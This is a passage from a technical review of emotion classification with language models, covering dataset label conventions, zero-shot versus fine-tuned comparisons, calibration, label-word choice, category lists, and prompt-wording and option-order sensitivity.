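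Pooling the datasets doesn't remove the problem. A single classifier trained on all three, with one shared output per label name, had a macro-F1 of 0.67 on BRIGHTER and 0.42 on GoEmotions, compared with 0.71 and 0.47 for classifiers trained on one dataset each. The XED score barely changed. Using separate outputs for each dataset restored the BRIGHTER score but only part of the GoEmotions one, so mixing the training texts may also have lowered the GoEmotions score.

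Correcting suspicious labels did not consistently improve results either. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol review labels that looked wrong, and revised the labels of between 10 and 31 training texts in each dataset. The trial was small, so a larger clean-up might still help.

### Opposite conclusions from the same tweets

A researcher may not need reliable labels for individual texts if the labels still show which of two collections has more of an emotion. Öhman and Koufakou tested this on two collections of English tweets from SemEval-2018 that they had not used for training, 6,837 tweets from 2016 and 4,144 from 2017. For each head, they ranked all the tweets together by their score for an emotion and compared the average ranks of the two collections. Ranking removes any difference that comes only from one head giving higher scores than another.

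The head trained on BRIGHTER scored the 2016 tweets higher on surprise than the 2017 tweets, by 2.4 percentile points (95% interval 1.2 to 3.6). The head trained on XED scored the 2017 tweets higher, by 1.5 points (0.4 to 2.6), and the head trained on GoEmotions found almost no difference. A study of whether tweets expressed more surprise in 2017 than in 2016 could therefore have found an increase, a decrease or almost no change, depending on which dataset its classifier was trained on.

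The human labels do not show which answer is right. The share of tweets they marked as surprise was 0.3 percentage points higher in 2016, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.2, which includes zero. The reversal is also small and affected only one of the five emotions. All three heads rated the 2017 tweets higher on joy, by 3.6 to 5.0 points, so changing the dataset did not change that conclusion. The intervals for surprise are not adjusted for the number of comparisons the team made, though each head gave the same direction in all three training runs.

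Reversals were more common when the team compared the test texts of the three datasets with one another. In 8 of 15 such comparisons, which dataset appeared to have more of an emotion depended on the head. Five of these reversals disappeared after ranking, so they came from differences in scale, but the other three remained. Each head had learned from one of the datasets in these comparisons, so the count is weak evidence of how often an outside researcher would find a reversal.

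### What happens to language models' scores

If datasets use the same label differently, a language model that always applies the same idea of joy or fear should do well on some datasets and badly on others. Results in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, November 2026) fit this expectation. Piccolo and colleagues asked five systems, all zero-shot, to label texts from ten social-media datasets in five languages as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Three of the systems were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

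The three best systems were GPT-6 Luna, a general language model from OpenAI; OpenAI Decisions, which uses the same model to choose among fixed options; and Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe AI. The team compared them with two encoders that they fine-tuned separately on each dataset. On average the best systems looked almost as good as fine-tuning, with macro-F1 scores of 0.706 to 0.708, compared with 0.717 for the encoder that the team could test on all ten datasets. The individual results for GPT-6 Luna show how little that average describes:

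| Dataset | Texts for fine-tuning | GPT-6 Luna | Fine-tuned encoder | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER, German | 1,388 | 0.85 | 0.71 | +14.2 |
| EmoEvent, English | 1,995 | 0.79 | 0.76 | +2.5 |
| SemEval-2018, Spanish | 2,368 | 0.84 | 0.82 | +2.2 |
| MultiEmotions-It, Italian | 1,305 | 0.59 | 0.58 | +1.4 |
| EMit, Italian | 1,432 | 0.82 | 0.81 | +1.2 |
| Universal Joy, German | 3,532 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −1.0 |
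| SemEval-2018, English | 4,257 | 0.78 | 0.80 | −1.3 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish | 2,569 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −2.4 |
| Universal Joy, French | 3,800 | 0.53 | 0.58 | −5.4 |
| GoEmotions, English | 24,802 | 0.56 | 0.78 | −21.5 |

The three leading systems were 13 to 16 points ahead of both encoders on BRIGHTER and 17 to 22 points behind them on GoEmotions. Most of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The BRIGHTER texts here are German, while Öhman and Koufakou used English ones, so the two studies did not examine the same BRIGHTER labels.

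Piccolo and colleagues suggest that the GoEmotions result comes partly from what that dataset counts as joy. They used the official grouping, in which joy covers every positive emotion. One of these is approval, which Demszky and colleagues define as having or expressing a favourable opinion. Its most typical words include "agree" and "yes", so a comment that merely agrees with somebody counts as joyful. Another is caring, whose typical words include "worry" and "careful". But Piccolo and colleagues described joy to the models as happiness, enthusiasm, amusement, affection and appreciation, and listed compassion under sadness and worry under fear. A model that followed those descriptions could reasonably label a kind, anxious comment as sadness or fear when its GoEmotions label is joy.

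The errors fit this account. Of the 2,034 GoEmotions test comments labelled joy, Jev classified 306 as anger and 169 as sadness, compared with 126 and 40 for the fine-tuned encoder. These errors also lower the scores for the other emotions, which have far fewer texts. For example, only 320 test comments are labelled sadness. If Jev had identified all of them and its only errors had been the 169 joy comments, its F1 for sadness would have been 0.79. Its actual F1 was 0.49, so the labelling of joy cannot be the only problem.

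This explanation is unproved, and some evidence suggests a different one. GoEmotions is the only large dataset in the study, and a model fine-tuned on nearly 25,000 texts might have done best whatever the label meant. Strands Decider 2B, a much smaller decision model, scored 0.65 on GoEmotions, better than the three leading systems, and did better on joy. Only its developer knows what it was trained on, so it may have learned a similar convention or seen similar data. Fine-tuning the encoder on increasingly large samples of GoEmotions would help show whether its advantage comes from the label's meaning or the amount of training data.

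The BRIGHTER result is also hard to explain. The encoder had 1,388 training texts, which may have been too few, and it did especially badly on fear. But EMit and MultiEmotions-It had about as many texts, and the zero-shot systems had no significant advantage on those datasets.

### Why the average hides the gap

Averaging the differences cancels large errors in opposite directions. The ten differences for GPT-6 Luna average −1.0 point, but the average would be +1.3 without GoEmotions and −2.7 without BRIGHTER. Whether language models seem to beat fine-tuning in a study like this depends on which datasets it includes, and adding a dataset with an unusual definition of joy could change the result more than using a better model would.

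The comparison also depends on how the datasets are weighted. When Piccolo and colleagues weighted each dataset by its number of test texts, which gives GoEmotions and BRIGHTER the most influence, the fine-tuned encoders led by 1.3 to 2.2 points, and the intervals excluded zero. With equal weights, it was unclear whether there was a real difference.

Piccolo and colleagues estimated that on an eleventh dataset Jev could score anywhere from 22 points behind the fine-tuned encoder to 20 points ahead, which is the range that matters to someone with a new collection. Rewording the question and reordering the options typically moved the three leading systems by only about one point. The team recommends that studies report the difference on each dataset and a range for new ones, alongside any average.

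Analysts can also look for the problem in their own texts. Öhman and Koufakou advise checking whether a conclusion holds when the classifier is trained on a different dataset. Their whole study took about ten hours on a graphics processor, so the check takes little computing. An analyst who uses a language model to compare anger in two sets of complaints could run classifiers trained on GoEmotions, XED and BRIGHTER on the same complaints. If all three find more anger in the same set, the finding does not depend on how anger was labeled in one dataset. If the results differ, people need to label a sample of the complaints using a written definition, and the analyst should score the language model's answers against those labels.

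## Choosing the emotion categories and the words that name them

After deciding what "joy" means in the reference labels, an analyst still has to convey that meaning in the prompt. Often the prompt only lists the category names, so the model has to infer from the word "joy" whether a polite thank-you counts. The analyst also chooses how many categories to offer and what to call them, and either choice can change the scores even if the texts, the model and the reference labels stay the same.

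### How a category becomes an answer

A generative language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt offers the labels "happy" and "excited", the probability of the category *happy* is the probability the model assigns to the word "happy" at the point where it gives its answer.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, read the probabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in this way and found that some words start with a higher probability than others. In a test on DBPedia, a collection in which 14 topics are equally common, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a label more often when the label's name was more common in general text (correlation 0.67).

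Their remedy is to measure the head start and divide it out. The analyst keeps the prompt but replaces the text with a content-free input such as "N/A", then records the probability of each label. Since "N/A" contains no evidence for any label, Zhao and colleagues treat differences between those probabilities as bias. In one sentiment prompt with one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% for "N/A", when an unbiased model would have given it 50%. The corrected score is:

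corrected score = probability for the text / probability for the content-free input

Here is an invented case with IEMOCAP's six labels, in which the other four labels have the same probabilities for the text as for "N/A":

| Label word | Probability for the text | Probability for "N/A" | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| excited | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| each of the other four | unchanged | unchanged | 1.00 |

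Before the correction, "happy" scores higher than "excited". Afterwards "excited" scores higher, because the text doubled its usual probability and lowered that of "happy". On a logarithmic scale, dividing by a label's usual probability subtracts a fixed amount from that label's score, so the correction resembles the constant shift that brought many of the classifiers trained on different datasets into agreement.

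With no examples in the prompt, this correction raised the accuracy of the largest version of GPT-3 from 22.0% to 59.7% on the 14 topics, from 43.9% to 73.9% on a set of news stories with four topics, and from 71.6% to 75.8% on film reviews with only two labels. The choice of content-free input made some difference, but strings of random letters worked about as well as "N/A". *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) tested the correction on the open model Bloom and found a smaller benefit. With eight examples in the prompt, average accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.4%, and on some tasks it fell.

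None of Zhao and colleagues' datasets concerns emotion. Unlike a topic label, "neutral" is a correct answer for "N/A", so a good emotion classifier should give it a high probability, and the correction would treat that as a bias to remove. Suppose a model gives "neutral" 0.80 and "surprise" 0.02 for "N/A", and 0.90 and 0.03 for a train timetable. The corrected scores for the timetable are 1.13 for "neutral" and 1.50 for "surprise", so the correction changes its label from "neutral" to "surprise". An analyst could correct only the emotion words against one another and leave "neutral" alone, but that needs testing on labelled texts first. The method also requires the model's probabilities, so someone who receives only the chosen label can't use it.

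### When "happy" became "happiness"

The best-known example of a label word changing an emotion score comes from *Bias in Emotion Recognition with ChatGPT* (Wake, Kanehira and colleagues, 2023). The Microsoft team tested GPT-3.5 on four dialogue datasets (IEMOCAP, MELD, EmoryNLP and DailyDialog). Each prompt contained the earlier lines of the conversation, the line to label and the dataset's own list of emotions, and asked for exactly one label. They then fine-tuned the model on a mix of about 4,800 labelled lines from all four datasets and repeated the test.

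The four datasets use four different words for roughly the same feeling, and the scores differ widely:

| Dataset | Label word | F1, zero-shot | F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | happiness | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| MELD | joy | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| EmoryNLP | joyful | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| IEMOCAP | happy | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The label word is only one of several possible reasons. Wake and colleagues excluded the neutral category from the DailyDialog scores, and most lines in that dataset are neutral, so the model had far fewer chances to label a line happy by mistake. IEMOCAP has a separate label for "excited", which can fit the same lines as "happy".

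To isolate the effect of the word, Wake and colleagues replaced "happy" with "happiness" in the IEMOCAP prompt and ran the fine-tuned model again. F1 for the category rose from 0.22 to 0.43, as precision rose from 0.24 to 0.41 and recall from 0.20 to 0.45. F1 for the other categories fell little or not at all, with anger down 0.03, and the weighted average over all six categories rose from 0.58 to 0.62.

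This is good evidence that a label word can matter, but weak evidence that "happiness" is a better word than "happy". Wake and colleagues made the change only on the fine-tuned model, which had learned from IEMOCAP lines labelled "happy" and DailyDialog lines labelled "happiness", and was extremely good at labelling the DailyDialog lines. Renaming the category may therefore have switched the model from IEMOCAP's labelling convention to DailyDialog's, which happened to suit the IEMOCAP lines better. If so, a model that had never trained on DailyDialog would gain little or nothing from the new word. Making the same change zero-shot, or after fine-tuning on IEMOCAP alone, would distinguish the two explanations.

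Some of these differences may also be noise. When Wake and colleagues ran the same zero-shot prompts on MELD twice, the two runs agreed with a kappa of only 0.65. If chance agreement was about 0.4, the model changed its label on roughly one line in five. A gain of 21 points is large for random variation, but it comes from one word in one dataset.

EmoryNLP's seven labels include "powerful" and "peaceful", and GPT-3.5 had a zero-shot F1 of 0.00 for the first and 0.03 for the second. It found none of the powerful lines and 2% of the peaceful ones, and it labelled far too many lines as neutral. Wake and colleagues suspect that the model connects text more easily with emotion names that are common in research. When they asked it to list the usual labels, it gave those of Ekman and Plutchik. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, the solution would be to rename the categories or describe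 each one in a sentence.

But the human annotators of EmoryNLP also agreed little on the seven labels, and a better word can't fix a category that people apply inconsistently. Fine-tuning raised F1 to only 0.13 for each of the two categories, and the weighted average for the whole dataset fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33.

### Names, synonyms and definitions

Besides renaming an emotion, an analyst could offer several synonyms for it or write out a definition. Researchers compared these options systematically on entailment models, an older kind of system that estimates how likely it is that one sentence implies another. To classify "I won a trip to Greece in a competition", the analyst pairs it with "This person feels happy", "This person feels angry" and so on, and picks the emotion whose sentence gets the highest probability.

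In *Natural Language Inference Prompts for Zero-shot Emotion Classification in Text across Corpora*, Plaza-del-Arco, Martín-Valdivia and Klinger (2022) tested eight ways of representing an emotion on tweets, sentences from blogs and the self-reports in ISEAR. The representations included the bare name, the name inside "This text expresses …" or "This person feels …", six synonyms whose probabilities they averaged, and a definition from the dictionary database WordNet.

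No wording was best for every dataset. Among the prompts with a single phrase per emotion, the bare name was best for the tweets, "This text expresses …" for ISEAR and "This person feels …" for the blogs. The pattern was the same for all three models tested, so the best wording depended more on the texts and their labels than on the model. The bare name may have worked best for the tweets because their reference labels were hashtags that the writers had attached, such as #anger, and it is the wording closest to a hashtag. A prompt can thus score well because it imitates the way a dataset got its labels, and such a prompt may not do well on other tweets.

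Definitions did worst. WordNet defines sadness as emotions people experience when not in a state of well-being, which fits fear and anger just as well. An analyst could write a definition that separates sadness from similar emotions, so this result counts against WordNet's definition more than against definitions in general.

Synonyms usually helped, although not on the tweets. Going further, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues replaced the synonyms with every word that a large lexicon associates with an emotion, including concrete ones such as "gift" for joy. They also averaged the results of the other prompts to avoid having to pick one. The macro-F1 scores of the strongest of the three models were:

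| Approach | Tweets | Blogs | ISEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt without the lexicon | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Average of those prompts | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Lexicon words | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Any prompt correct | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

An analyst can find the best single prompt only by scoring all of them against labelled texts. Averaging across the prompts scores two to four points lower but needs no labels, so it suits anyone starting on a new collection. The fourth row counts a text as correct if at least one prompt got it right. This requires the answers, so it can't be used as a method, but it shows that different wordings often succeed on different texts. The texts that every prompt got right tended to name the feeling outright, with words such as "angry" or "ashamed", so prompt wording matters most for texts that only imply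 an emotion.

Bareiß, Klinger and Barnes (2024) retested seven of these prompt types, in English and in translation, with six multilingual models and texts in 18 languages. Definitions again came last, and bare names or sets of synonyms usually came first. "This person feels …", the best phrase for the blogs in the earlier study, was among the worst here. English prompts did as well as machine translations into the language of the text, or slightly better. On Facebook posts from 18 languages, their macro-F1 was 0.025 higher on average. The ranking of the prompts was fairly stable across languages, so an analyst who finds good English label words can reasonably try them first on other languages. The models were weak, though, with macro-F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.5, and the ranking was different for one of them, which had been trained on a much wider mix of tasks.

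An entailment model scores one sentence at a time, while a generative model is given the whole list and outputs a word from it. Findings about particular phrases may therefore not transfer between them.

### Swapping label words in generative models

The most thorough comparison of label words for generative models tested stance classification, not emotion. In stance classification, a model decides whether a text supports or opposes a claim, and datasets use many pairs of words for these two positions, such as "agree" and "disagree" or "pro" and "con". In *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024) swapped in synonyms for the label words on nine datasets and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. They used Flan-T5 and two versions of Llama 3, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

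Changing only the label words changed the score by more than 0.1 on every dataset with every model, and by more than 0.2 on over half of the datasets. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 scored anywhere from 0.300 to 0.898, but its average over all the word sets was 0.805, so the usual risk is smaller than the range suggests. Most sets worked well and a few failed badly, typically because the model chose the same word for nearly every text. For example, when the options were "support", "deny" and "neither", Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" whatever the text was. Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias toward certain answers in GPT-3.

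Lengthening the labels from "agree" to "agree with the claim" didn't make much difference on average. Nor did changing the order of the options, though it could help or hurt considerably with particular words.

Li and colleagues also looked for a way to choose words without labelled data. They found that good label words tended to produce fewer extreme values among the activations in the model's last layer, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a word. They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie very far from the rest:

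kurtosis = average of (value − mean)⁴ / (average of (value − mean)²)²

The method tries each candidate set on 100 unlabelled texts and keeps the one with the lowest average kurtosis. On one dataset it raised Llama 3's score from 0.549 with the original words to 0.768, and it beat the original words in most of the other tests. It sometimes did worse, as on a collection of news topics, where the larger Flan-T5 model's score fell from 0.918 to 0.774. Li and colleagues point out that Flan-T5 had trained on that collection with its original labels. A model may therefore do best with a dataset's own words because it saw them in training, and the same may be true of "happiness".

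The best words also differed more between models than between datasets, so an analyst who copies label words from a study that used another model has little reason to expect the same benefit. Using kurtosis on one's own model requires access to its internals, which companies do not usually offer for their strongest models.

Labelled examples in the prompt can make the choice of label words matter much less. In *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) put 16 examples in each prompt and asked a GPT-3 model whether film reviews were positive or negative. Accuracy was 96.9% with the labels "positive" and "negative", 96.3% with "great" and "terrible", and 95.1% with the arbitrary strings "Cf" and "Ng". The examples had shown the model what each label stood for, but swapping the meanings of "positive" and "negative" greatly reduced accuracy. Two opposite sentiments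 are much easier to convey through examples than 27 overlapping emotions, so this result may not hold for a long list of emotions.

None of the models in these comparisons is newer than 2024. Rewording the question barely changed the scores of GPT-6 Luna and the other leading systems that Piccolo and colleagues tested in November 2026, but that is weak evidence about the effect of renaming the categories. Rewording leaves the task the same, while "happiness" and "joy" may cover different texts, so a model with an excellent command of English would have good reason to treat them differently. Even a perfect labeller should change its answers when "frustration" replaces "anger".

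### How many categories to offer

When a short list of categories groups mild feelings under a stronger word, a model may label the mild ones neutral. In *Uncovering the Causes of Emotions in Software Developer Communication Using Zero-shot LLMs*, Imran, Chatterjee and Damevski (2023) asked three models to label comments from GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. The reference labels were anger, love, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. When the prompt offered only those six and "Neutral", the models often answered "Neutral" to comments that carried a milder emotion. One developer called an on-screen keyboard "really annoying". The annotators had counted this as annoyance and therefore as anger, but all three models labelled it neutral.

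Imran and colleagues then offered the 27 GoEmotions labels and merged the answers back into the six, so that "annoyance" counted as anger and "gratitude" as love. Micro-F1 rose for every model:

| Model | Six emotions offered | 27 offered, then merged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.234 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4 | 0.355 | 0.482 |
| flan-alpaca | 0.424 | 0.506 |

A fine-tuned RoBERTa model reached 0.592, so the longer list closed only part of the gap. Still, the improvement is large for a change that takes almost no effort. The finer words probably helped by showing what each category includes. In this dataset "love" includes liking, caring and gratitude, which a prompt containing only the word "love" doesn't specify. If the model can answer "gratitude", the analyst can use the merging table to convert that answer to "love".

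The same method might help with GoEmotions itself, whose official grouping counts caring as joy. A model given the 27 original labels could label an anxious, kind comment "caring", and the grouping would then convert that to joy.

Longer lists of labels did not always help. On a sample of 400 comments, GPT-3.5 scored 0.419 with the 27 GoEmotions labels, 0.341 with 34 labels from a psychological classification and 0.201 with all 140 emotions in that classification. The lists differ in more than length, since Demszky and colleagues designed the GoEmotions labels for written comments, unlike the psychological classification. But the list of 140 contains many near-duplicates, such as "gladness", "happiness" and "delight". The models also gave more answers that were not on the list when it was longer, and GPT-4 gave 50% more of them with all 140 emotions than with six.

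The merged score also hides a sharp drop on fear, where GPT-4's F1 fell from 0.353 with the six basic emotions to 0.049 with the 27 labels. Imran and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers such as "Worry" and "Concern", which are not among the 27. Their counts suggest that such answers explain only part of the drop. Of the 140 emotional test comments that all three models got wrong, 35 were fearful, but GPT-4 answered outside the list on only five of the 140. Many of the fearful comments are worried questions about code, such as whether a change will break something. The longer list includes "confusion" and "curiosity", which suit a question quite well and which the merging table counts as surprise, so GPT-4 may have chosen them instead of fear.

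The rule for answers outside the list therefore matters too. Imran and colleagues accepted small variations such as "Confused" for "Confusion". Accepting "Worry" as fear would be just as defensible here, because the dataset's classification puts worry under fear. An analyst should write down such rules before scoring, since deciding case by case makes it easy to accept only the variations that raise the score.

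Niu and Mower Provost (2025), in *Contrastive Distillation of Emotion Knowledge from LLMs for Zero-Shot Emotion Recognition*, give GPT-4's scores with three lengths of list, next to those of a BERT model that they fine-tuned on each dataset:

| Dataset | Categories | GPT-4, zero-shot | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 27 | 0.319 | 0.477 |
| SemEval-2018 | 11 | 0.486 | 0.563 |
| ISEAR | 7 | 0.728 | 0.677 |

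Macro-F1 falls as the list of categories gets longer, and GPT-4 beats BERT only on the shortest list. The table doesn't isolate the effect of list length, because the texts, the annotators and the number of labels per text also differ. The low score on 27 categories is also partly due to the reference labels, since people other than the annotators often preferred GPT-4's answers.

### Leaving the list open

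The analyst can also let the model name emotions without a list. Niu and Mower Provost asked GPT-4 to describe the writer's emotions in its own words for 43,400 GoEmotions comments. GPT-4 gave about two terms per comment and used 2,173 distinct terms in all, while the human annotators had 27 labels. Some terms were rarer words than any of those labels, such as "foreboding". Others added a degree ("faint optimism") or a cause ("fear of abandonment").

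The figure of 2,173 overstates the number of different emotions, because the team deliberately kept variants such as "fear" and "fearful" as separate terms. Even so, the open answers include distinctions that a fixed list would lose. "Fear of failure" and "fear of abandonment" would both become "fear", and a counselling service might want to tell them apart.

Open answers are hard to count, however, because someone must later match them to a closed list, deciding for example whether "a little bummed" is sadness or disappointment. Niu and Mower Provost automated this matching. They trained a small model, without human labels, to place each comment close to the terms GPT-4 had given it and far from the others, in a space where distance reflects similarity of emotion. To use a new list, the analyst places its label words in the same space and takes the labels nearest to each text.

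On SemEval-2018 this model reached a macro-F1 of 0.480, against 0.486 for GPT-4 itself, and on GoEmotions 0.299 against 0.319. The team estimates that it is more than 10,000 times smaller than GPT-4. On both datasets the team used some labelled texts to set a separate cut-off for each emotion, so these results are not purely zero-shot. On ISEAR, where there were no cut-offs to tune and the model took the nearest label, it scored 0.479 against GPT-4's 0.728. Mapping open terms to a fixed list thus lost little on the first two datasets but a great deal on ISEAR.

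For a company that sorts complaints, a workable compromise is to run an open prompt on a few hundred messages and read the terms that come back. If "frustrated" and "let down" appear constantly and "disgusted" almost never, the usual six emotions are a poor fit. The company can then list ten or fifteen words that occur in its own messages, define in a sentence any word that customers and analysts might read differently, and decide in advance how the words will be grouped into the broad categories it reports. People should label a sample with the same list. The company can then test two or three sets of label words on that sample and compare F1 for each category as well as the average. This would reveal a case like GPT-4's, where the overall score improved while fear almost disappeared.

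## Wording the question and ordering the answers

After choosing the categories and their names, an analyst still has to write the question and order the options. Two analysts with the same purpose will do this differently, but ideally the model would give both the same labels. The strongest models of 2026 come close to that when the list of emotions is short. Small and older models can gain or lose several points when a single verb in the question changes.

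### How to test a prompt

The basic test is to write several prompts that ask for the same thing, run them all on the same labelled texts and compare the scores. The label words, their descriptions and the rules for the answer should stay the same in every variant, because changing them changes the task.

The order of the options needs a design of its own. Suppose 60% of the texts are joyful and the prompt always lists "joy" first. A perfect model would choose the first option 60% of the time, and so might a bad model that tends to choose whatever comes first. Piccolo and colleagues avoided this problem with a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. They wrote four questions in Italian and gave each one a different order of the four emotions:

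| Variant | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | joy | sadness | anger | fear | Which main emotion does this message express? |
| 2 | sadness | fear | joy | anger | What is the dominant emotional state of the person who wrote this text? |
| 3 | anger | joy | fear | sadness | Which emotion best describes this comment? |
| 4 | fear | anger | sadness | joy | Which emotion prevails in this text? |

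If the order of the options makes no difference, a model gives a text the same emotion under all four orders, and that emotion is in a different position each time. Each position then gets exactly 25% of the answers, however common each emotion is, and any departure from 25% measures position bias. A model that always chose the first option would label the same text as joy, sadness, anger and fear in turn. In this particular square, each emotion also comes directly after each of the others exactly once, which balances any influence of one option on the next.

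A full square for 27 emotions needs 27 orders, which few analysts will pay for. A handful of random orders gives a rougher estimate.

Many models also give different answers to the same prompt, so a gap between two prompts may be nothing more than a gap between two runs. To separate the two, Piccolo and colleagues ran each variant twice and used these formulas:

run variance = average over the variants of (score in run 1 − score in run 2)² / 2

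prompt variance = variance of the variants' mean scores − run variance / 2

The first formula divides by two because both runs add their own randomness to the gap between them. The second subtracts half the run variance because averaging two runs removes only half of the randomness. If the result is negative, it counts as zero. Here are some invented macro-F1 scores:

| Variant | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
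|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The run variance is 0.00015, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The variance of the four means is 0.00029, and subtracting half of the run variance leaves 0.00022 for rewording, a standard deviation of 1.5 points. In this example, rewording the prompt changes the result slightly more than rerunning it does. Both figures are rough because there are only two runs per variant.

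Scores can also hide changes in individual labels: two prompts that each get 80 of 100 texts right may disagree on as many as 40. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, therefore proposes measuring inter-prompt reliability, the stability of labels across prompts with the same meaning, on the model of agreement between human annotators. For each pair of prompts, one calculates:

agreement = texts that get the same label from both prompts / all texts

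Twenty prompts make 190 pairs. The average agreement across pairs shows how consistent the labels are overall, and the standard deviation shows how much agreement varies between pairs. Agreement can be calculated without reference labels, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that labels every text "neutral" would have perfect agreement.

### Four wordings on 12,633 texts

Piccolo and colleagues ran their four variants on 12,633 test texts from ten social-media datasets in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, so each system gave 50,532 answers. Every prompt described each emotion in a few words. The team did not use labelled data to choose any of the variants.

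The team tested the three leading systems (Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna), the small decision model Strands Decider 2B, and Qwen3.5-2B, an open general-purpose model with two billion parameters. For each system, they calculated the standard deviation of macro-F1 across the four variants on each dataset, then averaged it over the datasets. They called a system stable if the upper end of the 90% interval for this average was below two points.

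| System | Standard deviation, in points | Upper end of interval | Largest departure from 25% for any position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.8 | 1.3 | −1.0 (third) |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 (fourth) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.7 (first) |
| Strands Decider 2B | 1.2 | 2.0 | +1.4 (first) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.3 | 8.5 | +10.6 (first) |

The three leading systems pass, but a standard deviation of 1.3 points still means that the best and worst of four wordings are typically almost three points apart. That matters for ranking these systems, because their average scores were within 0.2 points of one another and the choice of wording could put any of them first.

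Strands Decider 2B narrowly missed the threshold, mainly because of one Italian dataset with only 163 test texts. Qwen3.5-2B missed it by a wide margin, and its best and worst variants were 31 points apart on that same dataset. It also chose the first option about 36% of the time. If a company used a model with this bias and always listed "anger" first, the model could label roughly a thousand extra messages as angry in every 10,000.

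Size explains part of the problem. Qwen3.5-4B, which is twice as large as Qwen3.5-2B, had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and chose the first option 4.3 percentage points too often. Training also matters. Strands Decider 2B starts from the same base model as Qwen3.5-2B, but its developers trained it further to choose among options, partly by imitating Qwen3.5-4B, and it ended up steadier than Qwen3.5-4B.

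Qwen3.5-2B's preference for the first option is already present in the probabilities it gives to the labels. Piccolo and colleagues also tested the model without letting it write anything, by reading the probability it gave to each of the four labels and taking the highest. The standard deviation was 7.4 points and the excess for the first option 10.3 percentage points, almost the same as when the model wrote its answers. Forcing the model to answer in a strict format therefore won't remove the preference.

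### Rewording compared with rerunning

About ten days after the first run, the team reran the four variants on Jev and GPT-6 Luna. For Jev, the standard deviation due to the prompt was 0.7 points and that due to the run was 0.4. For GPT-6 Luna, they were 0.8 and 0.9. A one-point change in GPT-6 Luna's score after rewording a prompt is therefore weak evidence that the wording mattered, since rerunning the old prompt could shift the score as much.

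GPT-6 Luna's average score differed by only 0.3 points between the two runs, but 4.6% of its answers changed, or about 2,300 labels. A change to the model during those ten days could in principle explain some of this, but most of the changes are probably random, because GPT-6 Luna also labeled identical texts differently within a single run. The German BRIGHTER test set contains every text twice, and the two copies received different labels 4.0% of the time. The figure was 1.1% for Jev and zero for the other systems.

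The team left GPT-6 Luna's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, at its default. Lowering it may make the labels more consistent.

### The language of the instructions

The team wrote all the main prompts in Italian, whatever the language of the text, because that suited their intended application. They then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to translate the instructions for the German, Spanish and French test sets into those languages. One team member checked the translations, but no native speaker did.

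The change raised the scores of Jev and OpenAI Decisions by 0.6 points and left GPT-6 Luna's unchanged. Qwen3.5-2B gained 6.2 points, its standard deviation across the variants fell from 7.5 to 3.6, and its excess choice of the first option fell from 11.5 to 3.9 percentage points. A small model seems to choose the first option more often when it has trouble with the instructions.

The team tried English instructions only on the two smallest models, and both did slightly under a point worse. Qwen3.5-2B's excess for the first option rose to 17.6 percentage points, and it gave 178 invalid answers instead of 6. In the CEDAR results, by contrast, Gemma 3 27B did much better on Japanese items with pictures when the prompt was in English. An analyst who uses a small model on texts in another language should try instructions in both English and that language.

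### Why a longer list may be less stable

The steadiness of the leading systems is good evidence for tasks like this one, but this task made it easy to be steady. Piccolo and colleagues used only texts with exactly one of the four emotions, removing 5,237 that had several. They also left out neutral texts, so no system had to decide whether a message carried any emotion, which is probably where the wording matters most. A mildly worded complaint might count as anger if the prompt asks which emotion "prevails" and as neutral if it asks what the writer feels. A list of 27 emotions also contains many close pairs, such as annoyance and disapproval, and a small change in wording could decide between them.

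Each variant changed the wording and the order together, so the study can't show which of the two changed a score, and their effects could partly cancel. Running every question with every order would separate them, but would take 16 prompts instead of four. Four questions from one research team are also a small sample of the ways people might phrase the task.

Finally, the averages obscure the larger variation in small datasets, and the standard deviation of macro-F1 doesn't show how many texts changed label. Those changes will matter to a company that sends each angry message to a member of staff, but may not matter to an analyst who only wants the overall share of angry messages.

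### Larger effects in older models

Li, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Revise, Reason, and Recognize*, tested the smallest Llama 2 chat model, with seven billion parameters, on transcripts of the IEMOCAP scenes. They asked it for one of four emotions and averaged accuracy over the four categories, so guessing would score 25%. The original prompt scored 44.50%. Replacing "Predict" with "Select" lowered the score to 41.12%, and moving "angry" from first to third in the list lowered it to 40.87%. Each change lowered the score more than using automatic transcripts with about one word in eight wrong, which lowered it to 41.77%.

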